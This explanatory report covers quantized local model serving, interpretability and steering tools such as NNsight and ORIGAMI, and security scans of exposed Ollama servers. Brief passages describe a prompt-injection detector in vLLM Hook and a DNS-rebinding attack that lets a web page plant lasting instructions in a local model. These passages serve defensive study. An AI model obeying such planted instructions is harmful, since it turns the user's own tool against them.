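
llama.cpp keeps the result in a GGUF file, which holds the weights together with descriptive data about the model. The program can place some layers on the GPU and run the rest on the ordinary processor, so a computer can run a model that is too big for its graphics card. This flexibility goes back to the program's origins. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) recalls that Meta's official code for LLaMA presupposed fairly expensive Nvidia hardware, whereas Gerganov built llama.cpp on a library for ordinary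 processors.

Kurt compared 13 GGUF formats of Llama 3.1 8B on five standard tests of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. The table shows four of them beside the 16-bit original. The sizes were calculated from Kurt's percentages, and the speeds are for generating text on a server with 96 processor cores and no GPU.

| Format | Size | Average score | School mathematics | Tokens per second |
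|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16-bit original | 16.1 GB | 69.5 | 77.6 | 2.8 |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 8.5 GB | 69.4 | 77.5 | 5.0 |
| 5-bit (Q5_0) | 5.6 GB | 69.9 | 79.1 | 6.7 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_S) | 4.7 GB | 69.2 | 77.3 | 4.7 |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 3.7 GB | 65.5 | 68.3 | 9.9 |

Reducing the model to four bits cut its size by about 70% and barely lowered its score. The 5-bit version scored slightly higher than the original, though Kurt suspects this may be chance. The smallest 3-bit version scored nine points lower in mathematics, where one wrong step can spoil an answer. Versions with fewer bits were not always faster, since some formats take more work to unpack. The study covered only one model and five tests, none of which checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

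The damage from quantization can grow quickly below three bits. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. With the best method in the comparison, the perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 11.0 at 16 bits to 11.3 at about four bits, 12.5 at about three and 22.6 at about two. With GPTQ, an established method, it reached 358 at about two bits, so the model could barely predict text.

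Quantization also lets people run a larger model in a fixed amount of memory. Stuhlmann and colleagues compared models that fit into 24 GB. On a broad test of knowledge, Qwen2.5 scored 69% with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits and 79% with 32 billion at 4 bits, but the larger version took 78% more time per token. Two Mistral models of different sizes tied at 57%, so extra parameters do not always help.

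### What a laptop can hold

The rule for memory separates models that a laptop can hold from models that no tool can fit on one.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger because of the scales, and the KV cache needs room too. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits still fits comfortably on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, but a trillion-parameter model does not fit on any laptop. Even a desktop with 512 GB of memory, which Zhang and colleagues give as the current maximum for consumer machines of this type, would have only about 12 GB left for the cache, the operating system and everything else after loading the model at 4 bits. A person with only a laptop must rent hardware or use someone else's server to run a model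 of that size, however easy the software is to use.

Between these extremes, how usable the model is depends on the hardware. In *Silicon Showdown*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory. Quantized to about three bits, the model fitted on the card and produced 46.5 tokens per second. At four bits it did not fit, so llama.cpp ran a quarter of it on the CPU, and the speed fell to 2.3 tokens per second. At that speed, a 300-token reply would take more than two minutes instead of about six seconds.

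Apple computers avoid this sudden drop because their CPU and GPU share one pool of memory. An Apple desktop with 96 GB ran the 4-bit version at 13.1 tokens per second. Memory speed explains most of the difference from the Nvidia card. The Apple machine can read 819 GB per second and the 4-bit weights take about 35 GB, so it can read them at most about 23 times per second, which limits one user to about 23 tokens per second whatever the software.

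Some models avoid this limit by using only part of their weights for each token. Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each one. On an Apple computer with 64 GB of memory, it produced 52.3 tokens per second, ten times as many as the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It still needs memory for all 80 billion parameters, since any of them may be needed for the next token.

Cost is a smaller obstacle for an organisation with steady work. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested vLLM on Nvidia's consumer cards for small firms. It estimated that hardware and electricity cost about $0.02 to $0.09 per million tokens, with the purchase price spread over two years. The firm must still pay for the card up front, and the cost per token is far higher if the card is idle most of the day.

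### What Ollama automates, and what speed tests leave out

Anyone running a model without Ollama or a similar program has to make several decisions that require technical knowledge. Kurt counts a dozen or more quantization formats in llama.cpp alone and says most advice on choosing between them is anecdotal. Ollama reduces the work to one installation and one short command. *Flama* (2026) lists downloading, quantization and local serving among the tasks it handles.

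The program first downloads the model from its catalogue, usually in a 4-bit version unless the user asks for another, so the user doesn't need to know what GGUF or Q4_K_S means. The user also doesn't have to convert the model, which can take more memory than running it. Javat and Kazakov found that converting an eight-billion-parameter model to one of Nvidia's 4-bit formats took more than the 32 GB of memory on their card, although the card could run the converted model.

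Serving software also has to apply the right prompt template. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends, and the template puts the same markers around the user's words. A mistake in the template can ruin the output without any error message. In early test runs in April 2026, Zhang and colleagues loaded a bare GGUF file of Qwen3 into Ollama, and the markers were missing. The model had to sort reports of supply-chain incidents into categories, and the test program could not interpret about 92% of its answers. The fault disappeared when they took the model from Ollama's catalogue, which supplies the template with the weights.

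Ollama checks the computer's hardware and sets how many model layers to place on the GPU. It then starts a server that, by default, accepts requests only from programs on the same machine. The server has its own API and, like vLLM, one compatible with OpenAI's. LM Studio does much the same through a graphical interface.

Some difficulties remain despite this automation. Zhang and colleagues gave three prompts at once, one of them very long, to mlx_lm, another program for Apple computers. The program padded the shorter prompts to the length of the longest, which wasted 61% of the work. This hardly mattered on a machine with 64 GB of memory, but on one with 32 GB the job took two and a half times as long as running the prompts one after another, and no message explained why. In the same month, an update to a library that several of these programs share broke three of them. An experienced user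 would suspect memory or a recent update, while a beginner might think the model was bad.

None of these benchmarks measures how often beginners succeed. Engineers chose the settings, fixed the failures and counted tokens per second, so a program can rank first even if most newcomers give up during installation. The results do show who lacks the necessary hardware, since 500 GB of weights won't fit into a 16 GB laptop however much help the user gets. But they don't show how many people lack only the skill, which was the figure that distinguished the two imaginary countries of phishers. To estimate it, researchers could give 200 people who have never used a command line the same laptop and ask them to set up a private chatbot. Half would get Ollama and half llama.cpp with its standard instructions. The difference in how many had a working chatbot after an hour would measure how much the easier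 tool helps.

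## Engineering tests of inspection software

Serving software runs fast partly because it discards most intermediate values as soon as the next step has used them, so a tool that reads or changes those values can slow the model down. Engineers have measured slowdowns ranging from about one percent to several times the normal running time, depending on the technique and the program that runs the model.

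### Hooks and activation patching

Most researchers run models in PyTorch, a free library that represents a model as a tree of modules. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each contains an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every token separately. A programmer can attach a hook to any module to copy or overwrite activations. A forward hook runs just after the module produces its output, and a pre-hook runs just before the module starts.

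Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used a pre-hook to make the model output "lie" instead of "truth". They applied it in the MLP in layer 16, counting from zero. This MLP expands the 4,096 numbers for each token to 14,336, which researchers call neurons, and then shrinks them back to 4,096. The hook set neurons 394, 5,490 and 8,929 to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the", just before the shrinking step. Later layers then used the altered result. This takes three lines of code in NNsight and six in plain PyTorch, including one that removes the hook so that it doesn't alter the next prompt.

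The experiment shows that three neurons can change the answer, but a researcher first has to find them. One way is activation patching, which involves running two prompts that differ in one detail, copying activations from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". They replaced the layer-5 activations for the last token of "Louvre" with those for the last token of "Colosseum". The model then completed the Louvre sentence with "Rome" instead of "Paris".

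The activations at that layer and position therefore held enough information about the landmark to determine the answer. The copy also carried over everything else the model had computed about the Colosseum, so one patch doesn't show which information mattered. Researchers usually repeat the test at many layers and positions. A full search of a ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model takes 320 runs, so speed matters even for a single question.

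### Probes

A linear probe converts an activation into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Suppose h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. If the researcher trained the probe to recognise false statements, it gives the statement a 73% chance of being false.

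To train such a probe, the researcher might record activations for 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements and adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The model's own weights do not change. A probe on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,097 adjustable numbers, so running it adds almost no arithmetic.

If a probe scores well on new statements, the activation contains information that predicts the label, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also have learned something that merely accompanied the label, such as length if the false statements were longer. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activation along w and checking whether the output changes.

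### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its trainer has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, because its training task is to rebuild the activation from a small number of features. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix and replaces negative results with zero, which is what ReLU means. The result f says how active each feature is. The decoder adds up the active features, each in proportion to its activity, to produce ĥ, a copy of the original activation. Training adjusts both matrices to make this quantity small:

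‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term measures the error in the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets its strength. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary's three features point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly with 3 units of (1, 0) and 4 of (0, 1), for a total activity of 7, or with 5 units of (0.6, 0.8) alone, for a total of 5. Training favours the single feature because its penalty is smaller. Some newer SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features.

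Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a name, such as "legal language". The name is their interpretation, and texts they did not look at may also activate the feature.

SAEs are far larger than probes. If an SAE for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 features for every number in the activation, it has 131,072 features. Its two matrices hold about 1.07 billion weights, or 2.1 GB at 16 bits each.

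### Steering

Most steering methods add a vector to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

Steering adds αv to a model's activation, where v is a direction and the number α sets the strength. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) find v by recording activations from the same layer with and without the desired behaviour, subtracting the second from the first, and scaling the difference to length 1. If the activation is (4, 1) when a model answers politely and (1, 5) when it answers rudely, the difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, −0.8). With α = 2, steering moves the rude activation from (1, 5) to (2.2, 3.4). A large α can make the text less fluent.

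Steering can also remove a direction. Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025), in *SDialog*, a toolkit for building and studying chatbots, use this formula:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

Here r̂ is a direction of length 1. The formula subtracts the part of x that lies in that direction. If r̂ is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Their toolkit lets a user attach the hook, choose the direction and remove that direction in a single line of code.

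### NNsight and the shared service

A hook has to run on the machine that holds the model. This is easy for a small model on a laptop. A model with 530 billion parameters takes about 1 TB of GPU memory at 16 bits, so it needs many GPUs spread over several machines. A researcher using ordinary hooks would have to obtain those machines, divide the model among them and make the experiment work on the divided model.

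NNsight (Fiotto-Kaufman et al., 2024) separates the experiment from the model's execution. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch operations inside a marked block of code, and NNsight records them in an intervention graph instead of running them immediately. For the "lie" experiment, the graph lists four operations: read the input to the last step of the MLP, set three of its neurons to 10, pass the result back to the model, and save the output. Connections called getters bring values from the model into the experiment, and setters return them.

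The combined graph must not contain a loop. An experiment can use a value from layer 5 to change layer 20, but it can't do the reverse in the same pass, because the model has already finished layer 5 by the time it reaches layer 20. NNsight can also test the graph on placeholder arrays that have the right dimensions but contain no data, which catches many mistakes before a large model starts running.

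The graph is a small text file that a researcher can store, send to a colleague or submit to another computer. With a single setting, the researcher can send it to NDIF, which keeps large models loaded and split across its GPUs. Each part of the model receives the complete graph and does its share of the work, and the server returns only the values the researcher asked to save. The researcher's own computer needs a description of the model's structure but not its weights.

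Sharing one loaded model among users takes fewer computing resources than loading a copy for each, but one user's experiment could interfere with another's. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, let researchers run any code on the server, so each needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF attaches each experiment to the shared model for one run and leaves the weights unchanged. In the 2024 version, users took turns, and the group planned to later combine several experiments in one pass.

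NDIF checks a user's permission through Hugging Face, the main distribution site for open models. Before submitting an experiment, NNsight has to fetch the model's description from the site, where the provider can restrict access to it.

According to its current documentation, NNsight now captures the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread, which waits until the model reaches the requested value. This makes the code behave more like ordinary Python, although it must request values in the order the model computes them. The 2024 case for safe sharing relied partly on a graph of recorded operations, so it may not hold for a design that runs the user's code directly.

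### Which models researchers study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF because they believed research on model internals was falling behind the models. To check, they took the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability and kept the 184 that reported experiments on the internals of standard open-weight models. For each paper, they recorded the largest model used and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which random guessing gets 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% covered only models that scored below 40%.

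In 2019–2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in research papers from the same period. By 2024, that ratio had grown to 10.3.

These figures show that researchers mostly worked on weak models, but they don't explain why. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cautiously suggest a lack of hardware, which is plausible. Researchers may also choose small models because earlier papers used them, or because a question about a basic mechanism doesn't need a large one. The sample came from a single survey's reference list, and the group estimated some missing scores from models of similar size. Small models have also improved. Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on one graphics card, scores well above 40%. If hardware was the main obstacle, researchers with access to NDIF should now be studying larger models than similar researchers without it. Comparing the two groups'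 papers could test this once enough have been published.

### Timings on research machines

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NNsight with baukit, pyvene and TransformerLens on a machine with four Nvidia H100 GPUs. They measured how long each library took to load a model and then to patch activations in a batch of 32 sentences. The sentences were like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The table gives times in seconds for two of the three models they tested.

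| Library | Load GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | Load Llama 3.1 8B | Patch GPT-2 XL | Patch Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| baukit | 3.1 | 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 5.7 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 20.6 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| NNsight | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

On Llama, all four libraries took about a third of a second to patch. TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it converted the weights into a standard format. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues concluded that researchers with their own hardware should choose a library for its features and ease of use.

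The original TransformerLens was built on that format. Its developers wrote one implementation that every supported type of model had to fit, so that code for one model would work on others. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, each new architecture therefore took extra work to add. Version 3.0, which TransformerLens (2026) announced on 17 April, introduced a new loader that supports 48 architectures, and the loading times from 2024 may not apply to it. Old code still runs, but the next major version will drop the original loader, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*.

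The group also compared running NNsight on its own machine with sending the same work to NDIF, using OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Local loading time grew nearly in proportion to model size, while NDIF already had the models in memory. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay. Remote execution was faster from about 3 billion parameters upwards, though the exact threshold depends on the network and on how many other users are waiting. A researcher who loads a model once and works with it all day saves less time by using NDIF than one who loads it for a single test.

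Petals, another way to share hardware, spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers. In a private test on one GPU, Petals and NDIF were about equally fast at ordinary text generation, but NDIF was much faster at patching. Petals had to send activations to the user's computer for editing and back, whereas NDIF edited them on the server and returned only the result.

### Why fast engines hide internal values

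These research tests used PyTorch in a mode that runs each operation separately, so hooks can run between operations. Serving engines such as vLLM combine or pre-record operations to save time, and two of these methods interfere with inspection.

FlashAttention speeds up attention. Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and each head gives every token a score for every token before it. With 16,000 tokens, the full grid of scores for one head has 256 million entries. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so storing every grid at two bytes per score would take about 524 GB. FlashAttention works through the grid in small blocks that fit in the GPU's fastest memory, adds each block's contribution to the result, and discards the scores. The result is the same, but the complete grid never exists in the GPU's main memory, so a hook cannot read it.

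The other is the CUDA graph, a recording of GPU work. To produce a single token, a model runs a long series of small GPU programs called kernels. Normally the CPU launches each one, and the GPU may sit idle between launches. A serving engine can record the whole series once and have the GPU replay it without the CPU launching each kernel. An ordinary hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so the replay skips it. A tool that depends on such hooks has to turn the recording off and run the engine in what engineers call eager mode, which is slower.

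With continuous batching, the mix of users in a batch can change with every pass, so a tool that should steer only one user's reply has to track which rows of the batch belong to that user.

### Adding inspection to vLLM

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 4 November version of IBM's plug-in for vLLM. A developer writes a configuration file that names the layers, positions and values of interest. A component called a worker captures or changes these values while the model runs, and an optional analyzer calculates a score from them.

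One example looks for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or web page given to the model. It measures how much of the model's attention goes to its original instructions, and treats a low amount as a warning. Its configuration file lists 41 attention heads of IBM's Granite 3.1 8B. FlashAttention discards the attention scores, so the worker saves queries and keys, and the analyzer recalculates the scores afterwards. The analyzer needs only the last token's query, so this takes much less work than recalculating the full grid of scores.

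Such a check reuses numbers the main model has already computed, so it can take less computation than the usual alternative of having a second model judge whether the text is safe. But a configuration file works only for the model it describes, and developers must find the right heads or train a probe before using the plug-in.

Version 1 places its capture and steering operations inside the CUDA graphs by default. Ko and colleagues say that this adds only a small delay, but they publish no timings. They also warn that capturing many values, or doing heavy calculations on them, can slow the server considerably.

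### Capturing every layer on several GPUs

Desai and colleagues tried to record every layer of models as large as Llama 3.1 70B, which they spread over four GPUs with 48 GB each. They wanted to apply the logit lens, a method that treats a middle layer as if it were the last:

z = W_out LN(h) + b

LN is the model's final rescaling step, and W_out is the matrix that turns the last activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Applying the formula to the activation h from an earlier layer shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

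Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so converting every activation to vocabulary scores at once would take about 31 GB for 1,500 tokens across 80 layers, at two bytes per score. The activations take about 2 GB, with 8,192 numbers per token and layer. Desai and colleagues therefore save the activations during the run and convert them afterwards, keeping only the highest scores. Saving the outputs of the attention modules and MLPs as well raises the total for saved data to about 5.9 GB.

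The paper's memory calculation is sound, but its speed figures are less trustworthy. It reports a speed-up of up to 41 times on Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.6 to 25 tokens per second. The slower program was the paper's own reconstruction of an earlier tool, and it ran the model again for each layer, so much of the gain came from avoiding that repetition. The summary gives speeds of 20 to 100 tokens per second, but the results show about 17 to 28. One caption still has a note to replace dummy values with measured ones, and a table of steering results includes layer 35 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers.

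### How ORIGAMI exposes the values

In *ORIGAMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) give the most detailed timings for inspection in a serving engine. They surveyed 20 published methods for reading or changing activations and found that they could describe how each one connects to a model by whether it reads or writes, what triggers it, which layers it uses, and where in a layer it acts. Their system, a modified vLLM, lets a developer specify these choices in a few lines of code.

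One example, written in eight lines of code, makes a model more likely to refuse certain requests. It compares the activation in layer 12 with a stored direction and, if the two are similar enough, adds a refusal vector in layers 15 to 23. Before the server starts, ORIGAMI inserts the GPU operations for this into the model's sequence, and vLLM records them in its CUDA graph with the rest of the sequence. The result from layer 12 stays on the GPU, so the later layers don't have to wait for the CPU.

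For each request, the server also keeps a row of ones and zeros marking which inspection programs apply to it. Every program checks the table of these rows as it runs, so one user's reply can pass through a probe while another's in the same batch does not, without changing the recording.

Attention scores needed a new kernel, FlashInspect. Most methods that use attention need only the large scores, so FlashInspect keeps those above a threshold and discards the rest. The difficulty is that a score is a share of a total, and the total isn't known until the last block. Suppose that the threshold is 10% and there are two blocks of three tokens:

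| | Raw weights | Total so far | Shares at that point | Kept for now |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Block 1 | 6, 1, 1 | 8 | 75%, 12.5%, 12.5% | all three |
| Block 2 | 10, 1, 1 | 20 | 50%, 5%, 5% | only the 10 |

After the second block, the final total is 20. The 6 has a share of 30% and stays, but the two 1s kept from the first block have fallen to 5% each, so a final pass removes them. The method can't miss a large score, because a token's share can only shrink as the total grows, so a token that falls below the threshold early will also be below it at the end. At a threshold of 1%, no more than 100 earlier tokens can qualify for each new one. For 16,000 tokens, that means at most 1.6 million stored scores per head instead of 256 million.

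During the run, FlashInspect needs space for scores that it later removes. If this space runs out, FlashInspect marks the output as incomplete. Blum and colleagues never saw this happen in their tests.

### What inspection costs in a serving engine

Blum and colleagues tested nine inspection programs, one at a time, on up to four models with 8 to 123 billion parameters. They sent the server 250 prompts as fast as it could take them. On average, total throughput fell by 1.84%. Reading one layer with a probe was among the tasks that slowed the server least, and changing every layer slowed it most. When no program was steering the model, the output matched that of ordinary vLLM token for token.

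With long prompts of 16,000 tokens, reading attention scores through FlashInspect cut throughput by 5.2%. Recalculating the scores cut it by 19.9%.

An operator can also switch programs on and off without restarting the server. When Blum and colleagues turned off six active programs one by one, the speed rose from 6,815 to 7,435 tokens per second. Each switch takes microseconds, whereas restarting vLLM took 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and lost the server's unfinished replies. Fast switching makes it practical to run a check that uses little compute on every request and a more demanding one only on requests that look suspicious. Anthropic has tested this arrangement on real traffic.

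The average of 1.84% leaves out SAEs, which add much more overhead. An SAE on one layer increased the delay between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%. SAEs on five layers increased it by 13.5% to 42.8% and cut throughput by up to 29.9%. The loss comes partly from extra arithmetic and partly from reduced memory. On Llama 3.1 70B, five SAEs took 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs, leaving less room for the KV cache. The server could handle about 35 requests at once with the SAEs active and about 50 after ORIGAMI switched them off and returned their memory to the cache. A company could run a probe on every request but might run SAEs only on a sample.

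Blum and colleagues steered one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much longer each new token took. ORIGAMI's biggest advantage was over general research tools.

| Tool | Added delay per token |
|---|---:|
| ORIGAMI | 1.2% |
| NNsight | 154% |
| TransformerLens | 443% |

At these percentages, a token that took ordinary vLLM 10 milliseconds would take about 10.1 milliseconds with ORIGAMI, 25 with NNsight and 54 with TransformerLens. The TransformerLens figure comes from a single run.

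This result is compatible with the 2024 test, in which NNsight and TransformerLens were about as fast as their rivals, because the two tests used different standards of comparison. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared research libraries with one another, on one batch of sentences at a time. None of those libraries used a CUDA graph, so lacking one didn't put any of them at a disadvantage. Blum and colleagues compared the tools with an optimized server that was generating text for many users. NNsight can be as fast as other research libraries and still be much slower than vLLM. The difference may be a fraction of a second for a scientist processing 32 sentences, but a company serving thousands of customers would need far more GPUs.

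Results from EasySteer, another steering tool, support this explanation. EasySteer was about as fast as ORIGAMI when it performed simple steering inside vLLM's CUDA graph, but in eager mode it increased the delay by 148% to 510%. Most of the added delay therefore comes from running outside the graph, which tools other than ORIGAMI can also avoid.

Blum and colleagues ran these comparisons on their own system, and independent tests could give different results. They used random steering vectors for models that had no published ones. This is fair for measuring speed, since adding any vector takes the same amount of work, but it doesn't measure whether steering those models succeeds. Where they had a real vector, such as the refusal direction for Llama 3.1 8B, they confirmed that it had the intended effect.

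ORIGAMI does not strictly isolate the memory of programs that run side by side, which is a more serious limitation for shared use. Each program gets its own working space, but nothing prevents faulty or malicious code from reaching another program's data. ORIGAMI also does not check whether a developer's custom GPU code is safe to use in a CUDA graph. An operator who wrote all the programs might accept these limitations, but a company that let several outside auditors install their own would need stronger protection.

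### Ready-made features

Training SAEs for every layer of a model takes a lot of computing power, so some groups publish theirs for others to use. The SAE test in Blum and colleagues' survey uses Llama Scope, a 2024 collection with millions of features from Llama 3.1 8B. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope the same year for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, and released a second collection, covering Gemma 3, in December 2025.

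Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people browse such collections without installing anything. A feature's page shows the texts that activate it most strongly and a suggested description, often written by another language model. For some models, visitors can also turn a feature up or down and see how the reply changes. Neuronpedia takes even less skill to use than NNsight because it requires no coding, but it covers only the models and features that someone has already prepared.

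Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme released circuit-tracer in May 2025 to show how features affect one another. It replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but are trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. It then estimates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the final token, and draws the result as a graph. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might link a feature for Dallas to one for Texas, and the Texas feature to the answer "Austin". The transcoders only approximate the original MLPs, so a researcher still has to check an important link by changing the feature in the real model.

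Each of these collections was trained on a particular model. A researcher can often move an NNsight experiment to a new model by changing the model name and a few layer labels, but an SAE trained on one layer of Gemma 2 won't give meaningful features for Llama, or even for another layer of Gemma 2. When a developer releases new weights, people can serve them and attach hooks within days, but someone has to train new SAEs before anyone can look up the model's features.

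## Usage data and internet scans

Software makers and surveys provide some figures on how many people run models themselves. Security companies add to these figures by scanning the internet for model servers that accept requests from anyone.

### Who runs models themselves

Morgan (2026), Ollama's chief executive, reports in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models* that about 10 million developers use the program every month and that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have it on desktop computers. Morgan sells access to open models and gives both figures in passing, so they need some caution. A company where only one employee has the program would presumably count towards the 85%. The monthly total may also include people who use Ollama only to reach models in its data centres.

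Dataiku and Databricks, which sell data software to companies, reported in September 2024 that 56% of 800 "global data leaders" were experimenting with self-hosted open models, according to IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026). Experimenting can mean a single trial, and a survey of managers leaves out students, hobbyists and others who run models at home.

Download counts are even harder to interpret. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that Ollama has had millions of downloads. But a company that reinstalls Ollama for each of 50 automatic software tests a day adds more than 18,000 downloads a year without gaining a user. A teacher who copies one downloaded file to 200 laptops adds only one download. People also keep models they rarely run. In SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of Ollama servers on the internet, machines on home and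 telecom networks held more models than servers rented from small cloud companies, but fewer of those machines were running a model when scanned.

A download count also doesn't distinguish beginners who lacked only the skill to run a model from engineers who would have managed without Ollama, so with ten million users, Ollama could have had a large or small effect on access.

### Privacy, cost and control

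Morgan writes that business leaders ask him where their data goes, who can see it and how long a provider keeps it. He presents open models as a way for a company to decide these things itself, because it can run them on its own machines or use a provider and region that its lawyers have approved.

He describes a financial technology company that used up 60% of its annual budget three months into a contract for a leading closed model. Engineers who chose the most expensive models by default accounted for 85% of that spending. The company then sent most of its engineering work to open models and kept closed ones for complex problems. After two weeks it was saving 30% on token costs. The seller chose this example, and it covers only one satisfied customer. The saving may have come from the low price of open models rather than from self-hosting, because many hosting companies sell access to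 the same models.

The worry about privacy has better evidence. Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent about two million prompts through AI hosting companies, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. Dragos planted unique web links and login details in the prompts, so anyone who used one must have read the prompt that contained it. Strangers made tens of thousands of requests with planted keys for Amazon's cloud service. Some of the prompts they read had carried a request for zero data retention, meaning the host should not store them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, dropped three of its providers.

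These findings support keeping sensitive text on one's own machine. They also weaken Morgan's advice that companies using an outside provider get a written promise of zero retention. But Dragos measured a danger without measuring how many people run local models because of it, and Morgan's clients are not a representative sample, so nobody can tell from this evidence how common each motive is.

### How a private server becomes public

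A local model protects privacy only if strangers can't reach it. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. It listens at 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself, on port 11434, a numbered entry point for network traffic.

To use a model from a phone or share it with colleagues, an operator may set the OLLAMA_HOST option to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on all of the machine's network addresses. SentinelLABS notes that this single change can expose a server to the internet. A home router will usually still block outside connections, but a rented server often has a public address.

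Ollama's local interface requires no login under either setting. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that a stranger who reaches the port can therefore list, use and copy the models, and load or create new ones.

Some operators expose a server without changing OLLAMA_HOST. Many people run Ollama in Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The example command in Ollama's Docker instructions opens the port to other machines, and Docker routes traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall. An operator can follow the official instructions, turn on ufw and still have an exposed server. Ollama's documentation also shows how to put the nginx web server in front of Ollama, but Cornelißen points out that this example only forwards requests, so operators must add a login themselves.

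According to Ollama's documentation and SentinelLABS, an ordinary Ollama installation does not listen on all network interfaces by default. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft*, the security company Cyera claims that Ollama listens on all interfaces when it starts. Cyera's description may fit Docker installations better.

Like Ollama, many self-hosted AI programs don't require a login by default. The security company Intruder found this by examining their source code, as it reports in The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026). The owners of the exposed systems it found may well have chosen self-hosting for privacy, but one chatbot showed strangers a user's entire conversation history. Intruder also found more than 90 open installations of programs for building AI agents, in sectors including government and finance,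 where a visitor could have changed what the agents did.

Even a server that other machines can't reach directly may be at risk. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a weakness in one way of connecting Nvidia's NemoClaw software to Ollama on Windows. A malicious web page could use DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a private address as part of the website the user is visiting. The page could then plant lasting instructions in the local model. A login would make this attack harder, because the page would also need the password.

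### The 293-day scan

The largest published study of exposed servers is by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, which maps devices on the internet. Both companies sell security products. Over 293 days, their scanners made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

That total includes every host that answered at least once. About 63,000 hosts, or 36%, appeared only once and accounted for less than 1% of the observations. About 23,000, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76%.

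The published totals also allow a rough estimate for a single day. The 7.23 million observations over 293 days average about 24,700 a day. Hosts in the core averaged about 240 observations each, which would fit a scan that recorded a host about once a day. If so, strangers could reach about 25,000 Ollama servers on a typical day, roughly a seventh of the headline number. That number may also count some machines more than once, since home internet providers change customers' addresses from time to time.

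SentinelLABS had trouble establishing who ran the hosts. Under one network classification, 56% were on fixed telecom lines, which include home connections. Under another, with broader categories, 32% were with the biggest cloud companies and 32% were on telecom and home networks. Between 16% and 19% fitted no category. A security team that wants to close an open server in a private home may have no one to call, whereas a cloud company can contact its customer or switch the machine off.

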